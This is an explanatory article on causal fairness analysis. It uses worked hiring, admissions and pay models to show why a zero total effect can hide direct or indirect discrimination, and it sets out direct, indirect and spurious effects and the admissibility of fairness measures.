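# Why a zero counterfactual effect does not rule out unfair effects

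## What does counterfactual fairness ask of a decision?

A decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or how much to pay them, is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their race, gender or other protected attribute been different. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe a pay system that meets this criterion for every employee but still pays a woman less than a man who performs equally well.

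### A small causal model of hiring

The phrase "had she been a man" needs an exact meaning before anyone can test a decision against it. Researchers in this field define it with a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model has one equation for each observed variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its causes and of background factors outside the model. A probability distribution over the background factors describes how people in the population differ.

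Take a firm that favours applicants with a science degree. Let X be gender, with the value x0 = 0 for women and x1 = 1 for men (a simplification, as most of this literature admits). W is 1 if the applicant holds a science degree, and Y is 1 if the firm hires the applicant. The equations below have the form and the numbers of a university admissions model by Plečko and Bareinboim:

$$
\begin{aligned}
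X &= 1 \text{ if } U_X < 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
W &= 1 \text{ if } U_W < 0.5 + 0.2X, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
Y &= 1 \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7W, \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The three background factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A low U_W means a strong leaning towards science, and a low U_Y means a good interview. The 0.2 represents social pressure, which means a woman needs a stronger leaning than a man to get the degree. Gender does not appear in the hiring equation.

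A unit is one individual, which in the model means one setting of all the background factors. Suppose an applicant has U_X = 0.7, U_W = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.4, and is a woman. Her 0.6 is not below 0.5, so she has no science degree, and her 0.4 is not below 0.1, so the firm turns her down. To find out what would have happened had she been a man, one intervenes on the attribute by replacing the equation for X with X = 1, then computes again with the same background factors and other equations. The threshold for the degree is now 0.7, and her 0.6 is below it, so she has the degree. The threshold for the job is then 0.8, and her 0.4 is below it, so the firm hires her. This is her counterfactual outcome, written Y_{x1}(u), where u is the unit. It differs from her outcome as a woman, Y_{x0}(u).

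In this model, gender changes the degree only for the 20% of people with U_W between 0.5 and 0.7, and the degree changes the hiring decision only for the 70% with U_Y between 0.1 and 0.8. The hiring decision therefore depends on gender only for the 14% who are in both groups.

### Mediators, confounders and the standard fairness model

The science degree is a mediator because gender influences it and it influences the outcome. Real cases usually contain confounders too. A confounder, Z, is associated with the protected attribute without being an effect of it, and it influences the outcome. COMPAS, for example, is a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. In the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim treat race as the protected attribute and a defendant's age and sex as confounders. Race does not cause age, but the two are associated in the data. The mediators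 are the numbers of juvenile and earlier offences and the degree of the charge.

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts every variable into attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome. It is a template for causal diagrams, with arrows from the attribute to the mediators and the outcome, from the confounders to both of these, and from the mediators to the outcome. A two-headed dashed arrow between the attribute and the confounders allows for an unmeasured shared history. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, so the model's real assumptions are the missing arrows. An analyst who uses the template doesn't need to know how the juvenile record affects the adult one, since both fall under W. But the analyst does have to assume that no other unmeasured common cause links the four groups, which is a strong assumption for court data. The template also separates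 the direct, indirect and spurious effects that can produce a gap between groups.

### What comparing groups misses

The most common fairness checks use no causal model. They compare groups. The total variation is the plain difference in outcomes between them,

$$
P(Y = 1 \mid X = x_1) - P(Y = 1 \mid X = x_0),
$$

and demographic parity holds when it is zero. In the hiring model the firm takes on 59% of men and 45% of women, so the total variation is 14 percentage points.

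Such a figure can mislead in either direction. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes the 1973 admissions at Berkeley, where the university accepted 44% of male and 34% of female applicants although acceptance rates within departments were about the same for both. It also gives a hypothetical example of the opposite case, in which an automated system decides which teachers to fire and teachers complain that it penalises those who start the year with a weak class. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong ones, so parity holds. But the school's neighbourhood is a confounder. In rich neighbourhoods, where only one class in five starts out weak, the system fires 25% of the teachers who have a weak class and under 7% of the rest. In poor neighbourhoods, where most classes start out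 weak, it fires almost nobody. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one.

### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, moved the comparison from groups to the individual. Their definition concerns a predictor, Ŷ, which is the output of an algorithm that estimates some outcome Y. In the notation used above (they write A for the attribute and X for everything else on record), the predictor is counterfactually fair if

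$$
P(\hat Y_{x}(U) = y \mid X = x, Z = z, W = w) = P(\hat Y_{x'}(U) = y \mid X = x, Z = z, W = w)
$$

for every prediction y, every combination of recorded features and every other value x′ that the attribute could take.

The evidence about the person is to the right of the bar and is the same on both sides of the equality. The subscript gives the value to impose on the attribute. The calculation has three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to infer the person's likely background factors. Action replaces the equation for the attribute with the imposed value. Prediction recomputes everything downstream of the attribute.

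The hiring model illustrates these steps, with the firm's decision as Ŷ. Suppose an applicant's file records only that she is a woman without a science degree. Her U_W must then lie between 0.5 and 1. If X is set to 1, there is a 40% chance that she would have had the degree. Her chance of getting the job rises from 10% to 38%, so the firm fails the test even though its hiring rule does not use gender.

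The degree can change in this calculation. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, paraphrase the criterion as a change of race while all other observed variables stay the same. This correctly describes the evidence, but a mediator may well take another value in the imagined world. The person's background factors stay fixed, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later paper by the originators of the criterion, interprets "other things being equal" this way.

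Counterfactual fairness was appealing partly because it catches proxies. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour alone, it overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term removes exactly race's contribution to the colour term and leaves a measure of aggressiveness. Deleting race from the data, the obvious remedy, would lead to the overcharging.

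Unlike equal group rates, the definition also requires someone to supply a causal model. Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause. Kusner and colleagues answer that intervening on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, some of them feasible, such as changing the names on job applications.

Researchers dispute how much counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that a predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, and that one that satisfies parity needs only a trivial change to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), one of the originators of counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts the first claim for a special case without confounders and rejects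 the second. His counterexample scores each person relative to their own group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the original scores are normally distributed, both groups then have the same distribution, so parity holds. But counterfactual fairness also requires that a woman one standard deviation above the average woman would have been equally far above the average man, had she been a man. Whether she would have been depends on how closely a person's two possible scores are related, which no data can settle because nobody has both. Silva's argument seems stronger, because parity yields counterfactual fairness only with a causal assumption that parity does not contain.

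### No change for anyone, or no change on average

Plečko and Bareinboim found the 2017 definition ambiguous and wrote out the readings it allows, this time for an outcome Y. The unit-level reading is the strict one. No individual's outcome may change:

$$
y_x(u) - y_{x'}(u) = 0 \quad \text{for every unit } u.
$$

On the population-level reading, the chance of a good outcome must not change among people who share the same recorded features:

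$$
P(y_x \mid X = x, Z = z, W = w) = P(y_{x'} \mid X = x, Z = z, W = w).
$$

They also list a hybrid that puts a particular unit inside the probability, which is how they transcribe the original formula. They prove it equivalent to the unit-level reading, because nothing is uncertain once the unit is known. Silva objects to the charge of confused notation and blames Pearl's habit of using the letter U both for random background factors and for an index of individuals. The original text gives him some support, since its formula has a capital U and its supplement explains that U can be random, with the distribution that the person's features imply. Taken literally, that is closer to the population-level reading, even though Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition is individual-level.

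The two readings are related by an average. Plečko and Bareinboim show that

$$
P(y_x \mid x, z, w) - P(y_{x'} \mid x, z, w) = \sum_u \left[\, y_x(u) - y_{x'}(u) \,\right] P(u \mid x, z, w).
$$

The bracketed term is the change for one individual, and the weight is the probability of that individual given the recorded features. If every bracketed term is zero, the sum is zero, so the unit-level criterion implies the population-level one.

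A zero counterfactual effect does not imply counterfactual fairness, because positive and negative individual effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a firm sends each file at random to one of two managers, one of whom hires only men and the other only women, and the records do not show who read which file. Of 100 women with identical files, about 50 get the job. If they had all been men, the other 50 or so would have got it instead. All 100 outcomes would change, but the hiring rate would stay at about 50%.

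Kusner and colleagues rejected a simpler test, which compares average outcomes across the whole population under each value of the attribute, because a decision could pass it while strongly discriminating against half the people and strongly favouring the other half. As the example of the two managers shows, their own formula still averages over people, but only those with the same features. In their supplement, they consider a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one, but set it aside as less elegant.

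The difference between the readings hardly matters for most algorithms. If a predictor returns one fixed score for each set of recorded features, the left side of the original formula puts all its probability on that score. The right side must do the same, so practically nobody's score can change. The readings can give different results when a decision also depends on something outside the record, as human decisions usually do. For example, a decision might depend on which manager opened the file.

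### Predictors and past decisions

Kusner and colleagues wrote their criterion for designing new predictors. In their loan example, the outcome Y is whether a client defaults, which may well depend on race in a world that treats people unequally. The lender cannot change that, but it can choose a predictor Ŷ that does not depend on race. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) acknowledges that this addresses injustice in the world only indirectly. For assessing decisions already in force, the 2017 supplement points to another quantity, the probability that a change of attribute would have altered the decision a person received. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) still states the definition for predictors, and extends it to algorithms that return a set of possible answers.

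Plečko and Bareinboim apply both readings to Y itself. In their pay example, Y is a salary that an executive has already set, so the criterion is used to audit past decisions. They treat detecting bias, making fair predictions and making fair decisions as separate tasks. Silva also warns against conflating prediction with decision-making, and admits that the 2017 abstract did so. A university can predict each applicant's grades separately, but it has a limited number of places, so an offer to one applicant affects the chances of others.

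Kusner and colleagues give designers an easy way to comply. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables, including background factors, that the attribute does not influence. They tested this by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Because they believed that race and sex had affected both entrance test scores and earlier grades, they used neither directly. One predictor used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The predictors' typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, respectively, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

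The proof shows that its condition is sufficient but not necessary for counterfactual fairness. A predictor can also be counterfactually fair if it uses variables that the attribute influences, provided that its overall dependence on the attribute disappears. Kusner and colleagues briefly note this possibility and add that it will not happen in general.

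## What are direct, indirect and spurious effects?

A gap in admission rates between men and women can come about in several ways, and its size does not show which. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with two models of a university, inspired by the Berkeley case. A group of applicants sues for gender discrimination. Their evidence is that the university admits men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. (This matches the gap in a widely used extract of the Berkeley data, which covers only the six largest departments and so differs from the university-wide figures given earlier.)

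### Two universities with the same gap

In both models X is again gender, and W is the department an applicant chooses, with 1 for the sciences and 0 for arts and humanities. Gender shifts the choice of department by 0.2, so 50% of women and 70% of men apply to the sciences. Only the admission equations differ:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Department model:}\quad & Y = 1 \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7W, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
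\text{Gender model:}\quad & Y = 1 \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + 0.14X, \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The department model replaces the degree in the earlier hiring model with a department. The university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, so it again admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In the gender model, the department doesn't affect admission, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap between men and women is 14 points in both models, but only the gender model contains direct discrimination. In Plečko and Bareinboim's story, the department model is true, and data scientists hired by the plaintiffs propose the gender model.

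A general version of the model shows why the gap cannot settle the dispute. Let gender shift the choice of department by λ, and let gender and department shift the chance of admission by α and β. The university then admits a share 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β of men and 0.1 + 0.5β of women, so the gap is

$$
\alpha + \lambda\beta.
$$

The department model has α = 0 and λβ = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gender model has α = 0.14 and β = 0. Many other combinations also give 14 points.

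The court could tell these two models apart if it had admission rates for each department. Men and women in the same department have equal rates in the department model, but rates 14 points apart in the gender model. Rates within Berkeley's real departments were roughly equal, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) also notes. This favours the department model, provided that no unmeasured factor influences both the choice of department and admission.

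### Three criteria for the true model

Plečko and Bareinboim define three structural criteria, which are yes-or-no statements about the equations of the true model:

- The direct criterion holds if the outcome's own equation uses X.
- The indirect criterion holds if X influences something that feeds into the outcome's equation.
- The spurious criterion holds if X and the outcome share a background cause.

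The criterion for spurious effects depends on what counts as a shared cause of X and the outcome. If X affects the outcome, anything that causes X also affects the outcome through X, so the 2022 definition would count every cause of X as a shared cause. In a version from February 2023, Plečko and Bareinboim remove the arrows that leave X before looking for shared causes, so a cause of X counts only if it also reaches the outcome by a route that avoids X.

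In the general admissions model, the direct criterion holds when α is not zero. The indirect criterion holds when neither λ nor β is zero, because the route through the department needs both links. The department model therefore meets only the indirect criterion. The gender model meets only the direct criterion, because gender still influences the choice of department but the department no longer influences admission. Neither model meets the spurious criterion, because the background factors are independent of each other.

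US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, the use of the attribute itself, and disparate impact, which results from rules that look neutral. A court never sees the true equations, so it needs quantities that measure how much each route contributes.

### Changing one route at a time

In 1996 a US appeals court said the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013) turned this test into a formula in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001.

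"Everything else the same" can mean two things when the attribute influences other variables. The first is that the mediator is fixed at a single value for everyone, for example by sending all applicants to the sciences. This gives a controlled direct effect, which may differ by department. The second is that each person keeps the value the mediator would have had for them under x0, which gives what Pearl calls the natural direct effect.

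Indirect effects are harder to isolate. Holding the department fixed blocks the route through the department, but the direct route can't be blocked this way because no variable lies on it. Pearl solved this by giving the outcome's equation one value of X and the mediator's equation another. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined the same quantities in 1992, calling them the "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect".

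Take a woman with U_W = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Set X to x0 and compute her department. Her 0.6 is not below 0.5, so she applies to the arts. This value is W_{x0}(u). Her admission result is Y_{x0}(u).
2. Set X to x1 in the admission equation only, and keep her in the arts. Her result is now Y_{x1,W_{x0}}(u).
3. Set X to x1 in both equations. Her 0.6 is below 0.7, so she applies to the sciences. Her result is Y_{x1}(u).

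In the department model, the admission thresholds at the three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. She gets in only when the threshold is above her 0.2, which happens at the third step, when her department changes, so the whole effect on her is indirect. In the gender model, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.24 and 0.24. She gets in at the second step, when the university treats her as a man, so the whole effect is direct. Both universities would reject her as a woman and admit her as a man.

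The second step produces a nested counterfactual, with one counterfactual value, W_{x0}, inside another. It is also what *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls "cross-world", because it combines a person's treatment as a man with the department that the same person would have chosen as a woman. Nobody can observe this combination directly, and whether we can work out its average from data is a separate question.

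### The sign convention

Averaging over the whole population gives the total effect (TE), the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE). Here y is short for Y = 1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{TE} &= P(y_{x_1}) - P(y_{x_0})\\
\text{NDE} &= P(y_{x_1, W_{x_0}}) - P(y_{x_0})\\
\text{NIE} &= P(y_{x_1}) - P(y_{x_1, W_{x_0}})
\end{aligned}
$$

All three are for the change from x0 to x1. From here on, a positive effect on admission therefore means an advantage for men. The nested term cancels when one adds the second and third lines, so

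$$
\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effect}
$$

in every model. *A First Course in Causal Inference* has the same convention. Plečko and Bareinboim instead take the indirect effect in the reverse direction, from x1 to x0, and subtract it from the direct effect. Their indirect effect for the department model is −14 points, and their total is 0 − (−14) = 14. The two conventions differ only in the sign of the indirect effect.

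In the department model, the university would admit 45% of all applicants if they were women, since half would choose the arts, with a 10% chance of admission, and half the sciences, with an 80% chance. It would still admit 45% if it treated them as men but they kept the departments they would have chosen as women. If they were men in every respect, it would admit 59%. The direct effect is therefore 0 and the indirect effect is 14 points. In the gender model, the corresponding rates are 10%, 24% and 24%, so the direct effect is 14 points and the indirect effect is 0.

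In practical terms, the direct effect is how much women's admissions would change if the university treated their applications as though they came from men. To illustrate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines a law against asking job applicants about their gender. If employers have no other way to find out, any preference that remains in hiring is indirect.

### When the two routes interact

Splitting the total effect is less clear-cut when the attribute changes how much the mediator matters. Suppose that applying to the sciences helps men but not women:

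$$
Y = 1 \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7XW, \text{ otherwise } 0.
$$

The university would admit 10% of applicants if they were women, 45% if it treated them as men but they applied to the departments they would have chosen as women, and 59% if they were men in every respect. By the formulas above, the direct effect is 35 percentage points and the indirect effect is 14.

In the reverse order, the applicants first move to the departments they would have chosen as men but are still treated as women. The rate stays at 10%, because applying to the sciences does not improve women's chances. When they are then treated as men, the rate rises to 59%. In this order, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 49 points.

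The 14 points in dispute arise only if both X and the mediator change. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* calls such a part a "mediated interactive effect" and counts it towards the indirect effect, as the convention above does. Pearl's own indirect effect holds X at x0 in the outcome's equation, so in this example it is 0, and his direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total. He recovers the total by subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change from the direct effect. In linear models the order makes no difference.

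The data do not determine which order is right. An auditor could report an indirect effect of either 14 points or zero for the same university, so anyone who publishes such a figure should state which convention they used.

In this example, the controlled direct effect is 0 in the arts and 70 points in the sciences. The natural direct effect of 35 points is the average of the two, weighted by the share of applicants who would choose each department if they were women.

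### Spurious effects

In the department model and the gender model, the total effect equals the gap between the groups, but this is no longer true when there are confounders. Suppose a third university admits 80% of applicants from cities and 10% of those from the countryside, and ignores both gender and department. Suppose also that 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants come from cities. The university again admits 59% of men and 45% of women.

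The figures are the same as in the department model, with hometown in place of department. But gender does not determine where people grow up, so hometown is a confounder and not a mediator. If a woman from the countryside had been a man, she would still have come from the countryside and had the same 10% chance of admission. The total effect is therefore zero, and the whole 14-point gap is spurious. The two models would produce identical admissions tables, so we need causal knowledge to tell the indirect effect from the spurious one.

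Spurious effects are disparities that arise through confounders, and they are real and can be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give the example of redlining, in which banks and insurers deny services at different rates in areas that differ in their racial make-up. Earlier research on mediation had mostly split up the total effect, which leaves out spurious effects. Zhang and Bareinboim wanted to explain the whole gap in the data.

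### Splitting the gap into three parts

To do this, they measured the effects within one group. For women, the three parts are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= P(y_{x_1,W_{x_0}} \mid x_0) - P(y \mid x_0)\\
\text{indirect} &= P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0) - P(y_{x_1,W_{x_0}} \mid x_0)\\
\text{spurious} &= P(y \mid x_1) - P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct and indirect effects compare the same women under different interventions. Together they make up the total effect among women, which statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. The spurious effect compares men with women given the value x1, so it is the gap that would remain if everyone were a man.

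Each line starts from the quantity that the line before it reached. Adding them gives

$$
P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_0) = \text{direct} + \text{indirect} + \text{spurious}.
$$

This is the causal explanation formula, rewritten so that all three parts are for the change from x0 to x1. Zhang and Bareinboim's version has minus signs because they take some effects in the reverse direction. They also use x1 for the disadvantaged group, whereas in the admissions models it stands for men. The formula holds for any form of the equations and any distribution of the background factors.

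For the three universities it gives the following results, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gender | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Hometown | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The choice of group can change the sizes of the direct and spurious effects. Suppose the third university starts to favour men from cities and admits 90% of them, but keeps all its other rates the same. It now admits 66% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 21 points. The direct effect is 10 points for people from cities and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women come from cities, so the direct effect among women is 5 points, and the spurious effect is the remaining 16. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version of the formula that measures the direct and indirect effects among men. Since 70% of men come from cities, the direct effect is then 7 points.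 The spurious effect in this version is the gap that would remain if everyone were a woman, which is 14 points.

A split for the whole population lies between these two. If the applicants are half men and half women, 60% of them come from cities, and the natural direct effect is 6 points. The remaining 15 points are spurious. For this part, Plečko and Bareinboim compare the admission rate if everyone had a given gender with the actual rate for people of that gender:

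$$
\text{spurious} = \left[P(y_{x_0}) - P(y \mid x_0)\right] - \left[P(y_{x_1}) - P(y \mid x_1)\right].
$$

The university admits 45% of women, but it would admit 52% of all applicants if everyone were a woman, which is 7 points more. It admits 66% of men, but it would admit 58% of all applicants if everyone were a man, which is 8 points less. The difference between 7 and −8 is 15 points. All three splits are correct, but they describe different groups of people.

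Counterfactual fairness concerns only the total effect, so it excludes spurious effects. Before it began to favour men from cities, the third university satisfied this criterion for every applicant despite its 14-point gap. In lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim list redlining, religious segregation and the gender balance between rural and urban China as real settings where spurious effects may occur.

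## What does it mean to call a fairness measure inadmissible?

The structural criteria are yes-or-no facts about equations that outsiders cannot see, while effects are numbers that an analyst can sometimes estimate from records. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the two with a property they call admissibility. A measure is admissible for a mechanism if it is always zero when the mechanism is absent.

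### The definition

Let Q(M) be 1 if the mechanism exists in a causal model M and 0 if it does not. Let μ(M) be the value of the measure in that model, and let Ω be the class of models under consideration. The measure μ is admissible for the criterion Q if

$$
Q(M) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(M) = 0 \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ in } \Omega.
$$

A measure is inadmissible if it breaks this rule in even one model. The two universities with the same gap show that the total variation breaks it for all three mechanisms. The department model has no direct mechanism and the gender model has no indirect or spurious mechanism, yet the total variation is 14 points in both. The same problem arises with real data. In the COMPAS data, the share of defendants classed as high-risk is 9 points higher among non-white defendants than among white ones, a gap that could arise with or without a direct influence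 of race on the score.

The direct effect, by contrast, is admissible for the direct mechanism. For one person, it compares Y_{x1,W_{x0}}(u) with Y_{x0}(u). Both results come from the outcome's equation, with the same mediators, confounders and background factors, and only X differs. If the equation does not use X, the two results must be equal, so the direct effect is zero for every individual and on average over any group.

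A similar argument works for the indirect and spurious effects. The indirect effect compares two outcomes that differ only in the mediators, so it is zero if nothing that X influences appears in the outcome's equation. If X and the outcome share no background cause, the outcomes of the women in the data are representative of what the whole population would experience if everyone were a woman. The same is true of the men, so the spurious effect is zero.

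Admissibility also depends on the class of models Ω. Suppose researchers send employers identical job applications, each with a randomly chosen male or female name. The name cannot affect the reply through qualifications, and it shares no cause with the reply. In models of this kind the total variation is admissible for the direct mechanism, so a difference in reply rates shows that employers respond to the name itself. When Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure inadmissible, they are referring to a much wider class of models, which may include mediators and confounders.

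### What a non-zero value proves

The definition runs from the mechanism to the measure, but an auditor has to reason in the other direction. The contrapositive makes this possible:

$$
\mu(M) \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M) = 1.
$$

If an admissible measure is not zero, the mechanism exists. A sample estimate is almost never exactly zero, so in practice the analyst tests the hypothesis that the natural direct effect is zero. If the analyst rejects it, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that direct discrimination is present. A test of the total variation could not support this conclusion, however large the sample.

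*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) has an example from the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that fairness researchers often use. Women in these data are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender is about 16 points. The 19-point gap alone does not show that gender directly influences income, but the 16-point direct effect does if the causal diagram is right. That is a serious condition, because "direct" only means that the effect does not pass through any mediator in the model. If gender affects income through something the census did not record, the analysis will count that route as direct.

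A value of zero does not show that the mechanism is absent. An admissible measure must be zero when the mechanism is absent, but it can also be zero when the mechanism is present. Even a measure that was zero for every model would be admissible for every mechanism, although it would be useless.

### The total effect is inadmissible

Counterfactual fairness requires the total effect to be zero, either for every individual or within every group of people who share the same recorded features. Proposition 3 of *Causal Fairness Analysis* concerns both versions. Plečko and Bareinboim state that each is inadmissible for the direct, indirect and spurious mechanisms:

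$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no direct mechanism} &\;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{total effect} = 0\\
\text{no indirect mechanism} &\;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{total effect} = 0\\
\text{no spurious mechanism} &\;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{total effect} = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Two tiny models are enough to prove this. In both, a coin toss decides whether X is 0 or 1.

In the first model, W = X and Y = W. For example, a firm might hire everyone who has a certain certificate, in a country where all men have it and no women do. The equation for Y does not use X, so there is no direct mechanism. But changing X from 0 to 1 changes W from 0 to 1, and therefore Y as well. The total effect is 1 for every individual, and so also within any group, such as the women without a certificate, which proves the first line.

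In the second model, Y = X, so the firm hires every man and no women. There is no mediator, so there is no indirect mechanism. The coin toss is the only cause of X and affects Y only through X, so there is no spurious mechanism either. The total effect is again 1 for everyone, which proves the other two lines.

The third line depends on the corrected spurious criterion of February 2023. Under the 2022 wording, the coin toss would count as a shared cause, and any attribute that affected the outcome would meet the criterion. The total effect would then be admissible for the spurious mechanism, and the third line would be false. Plečko and Bareinboim repeat the proposition unchanged in the corrected version, as Proposition 4.3.

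In the appendix to the final version, published in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* in January 2024, Plečko and Bareinboim prove the implications between their criteria and measures. If there is no direct mechanism, the direct effect is zero for every individual, and the same holds for the indirect mechanism and the indirect effect. If both effects are zero for every individual, so is the total effect. They list no implication from the absence of one mechanism to a total effect of zero, and the two tiny models would refute any such implication. They count the indirect mechanism as absent when none of the variables that X influences feeds directly into the outcome, so it is clearly absent in the second model, where Y = X.

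The same implications show that the total effect is admissible for a broader criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim call an outcome causally fair if there is neither a direct nor an indirect mechanism. Both effects are then zero, so the total effect is zero too. A non-zero total effect therefore shows that the attribute influences the outcome, but not whether it does so directly or indirectly. The firm that favoured science graduates, for example, failed the counterfactual fairness test because of an indirect influence alone.

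### False alarms and missed effects

An inadmissible measure can give a false alarm by being nonzero when the mechanism is absent. The concern about counterfactual fairness is usually the opposite, a missed effect, where the total effect is zero although a mechanism is present.

In their comment on Proposition 3, Plečko and Bareinboim write that the result matters because the direct and indirect effects may not be zero even when the total effect has been shown to be zero. This is true, but it does not follow from the proposition. Similarly, the fact that some people without flu have a fever does not show that some people with flu have none. To show that, we would have to find someone who has flu and no fever.

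Their pay example provides the equivalent of that patient. It is one case of a more general pay model, in which W is an employee's performance and Y is the salary:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W &= \lambda X + U_W\\
Y &= \alpha X + \beta W + U_Y
\end{aligned}
$$

If X changes from 0 to 1 and the background factors stay the same, performance changes by λ. The salary changes by α directly and by λβ through performance, so the total effect is α + λβ. This effect is the same for every employee, so the unit-level and population-level interpretations of counterfactual fairness give the same result. The table shows four versions of the model with β = 1.

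| | Total effect is zero | Total effect is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| **No direct mechanism (α = 0)** | λ = 0, total 0: correct | λ = 1, total 1: false alarm |
| **Direct mechanism (α = 1)** | λ = −1, total 0: missed effect | λ = 0, total 1: correct |

By Proposition 3, the total effect gives false alarms, because it is nonzero in some models that have no direct mechanism. The proposition does not cover models with a direct mechanism, so it does not show that the total effect can miss one. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with an example in which an executive's bias adds to men's salaries exactly what women gain by performing better, so the total effect is zero. More data would not correct either error, because both occur even when the total effect is known exactly.

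The total effect is prone to both errors, but some measures are prone to only one. Suppose an auditor of the pay model adds the absolute values of the direct and indirect effects, which gives |α| + |λβ|. This sum is inadmissible for the direct mechanism because it can be positive when α is zero. But it never misses a direct mechanism, because it is zero only when α is zero. The natural direct effect is admissible, so it never gives a false alarm, but it can miss an effect. Because it is an average, it may be zero if a firm favours men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones. Admissibility therefore does not prevent missed effects, and Plečko and Bareinboim use a separate concept, power, to compare how well admissible measures avoid them.

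Their comment adds in brackets that the spurious effect may also be nonzero. The pay example does not show this, because it has no confounder. The university that favoured applicants from cities but ignored gender does, because its whole gap was spurious. The total effect missed that gap because it excludes spurious effects, not because effects cancelled out.

### Composite measures

For the direct and indirect mechanisms, both errors arise because the total effect combines two effects in one number. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure μ decomposable if there are other measures μ₁, …, μₖ such that

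$$
\mu = f(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k), \qquad f(0, \dots, 0) = 0,
$$

where f is some non-trivial function. If all the parts are zero, the whole must be zero. The total effect is decomposable because it is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and the total variation is decomposable because it also includes the spurious effect.

Another of their examples is the covariance, a standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let Y_x be the outcome that each person would have if the attribute were set to the same value x for everyone. Then

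$$
\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(X, Y - Y_x) + \operatorname{Cov}(X, Y_x).
$$

Y_x is the outcome each person would have if everyone's attribute were set to x, so the attribute's influence on the outcome cannot explain any association between X and Y_x. The second term is therefore the spurious part of the covariance, and the first is the causal part.

In the pay model, the total effect is α + λβ, where α is the direct effect and λβ is the indirect effect. An auditor who uses the total effect to test for direct discrimination can make two errors. If α is zero but λβ is not, the total effect is nonzero and the auditor gets a false alarm. If α is nonzero but λβ = −α, the total effect is zero and the auditor misses the discrimination. A composite measure is one that can be zero because the effects it combines offset one another.

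Plečko and Bareinboim say the total effect cannot detect direct and indirect effects because it is decomposable. Decomposability is only part of the explanation, because the parts must also be able to have opposite signs and the function that combines them must let them cancel. For example, the sum of sizes, |α| + |λβ|, is decomposable, but its parts cannot offset each other.

Decomposability is not a demanding property in itself. Any measure is the sum of two halves of itself, and if both halves are zero, so is the measure. It becomes useful only if each part is informative about one mechanism. Plečko and Bareinboim build this requirement into what they call the Fundamental Problem of Causal Fairness Analysis. Someone starts with a measure μ, such as the total variation, and a list of structural criteria Q₁, …, Qₖ. The task is to find measures μ₁, …, μₖ that meet two conditions:

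1. μ is decomposable into μ₁, …, μₖ.
2. Each μᵢ is admissible for the corresponding criterion Qᵢ.

The first condition makes the parts account for the whole gap, and the second ensures that a non-zero part is evidence of a particular mechanism. Splitting the total variation in half would meet the first condition but not the second, because each half is 7 points in both the department model and the gender model.

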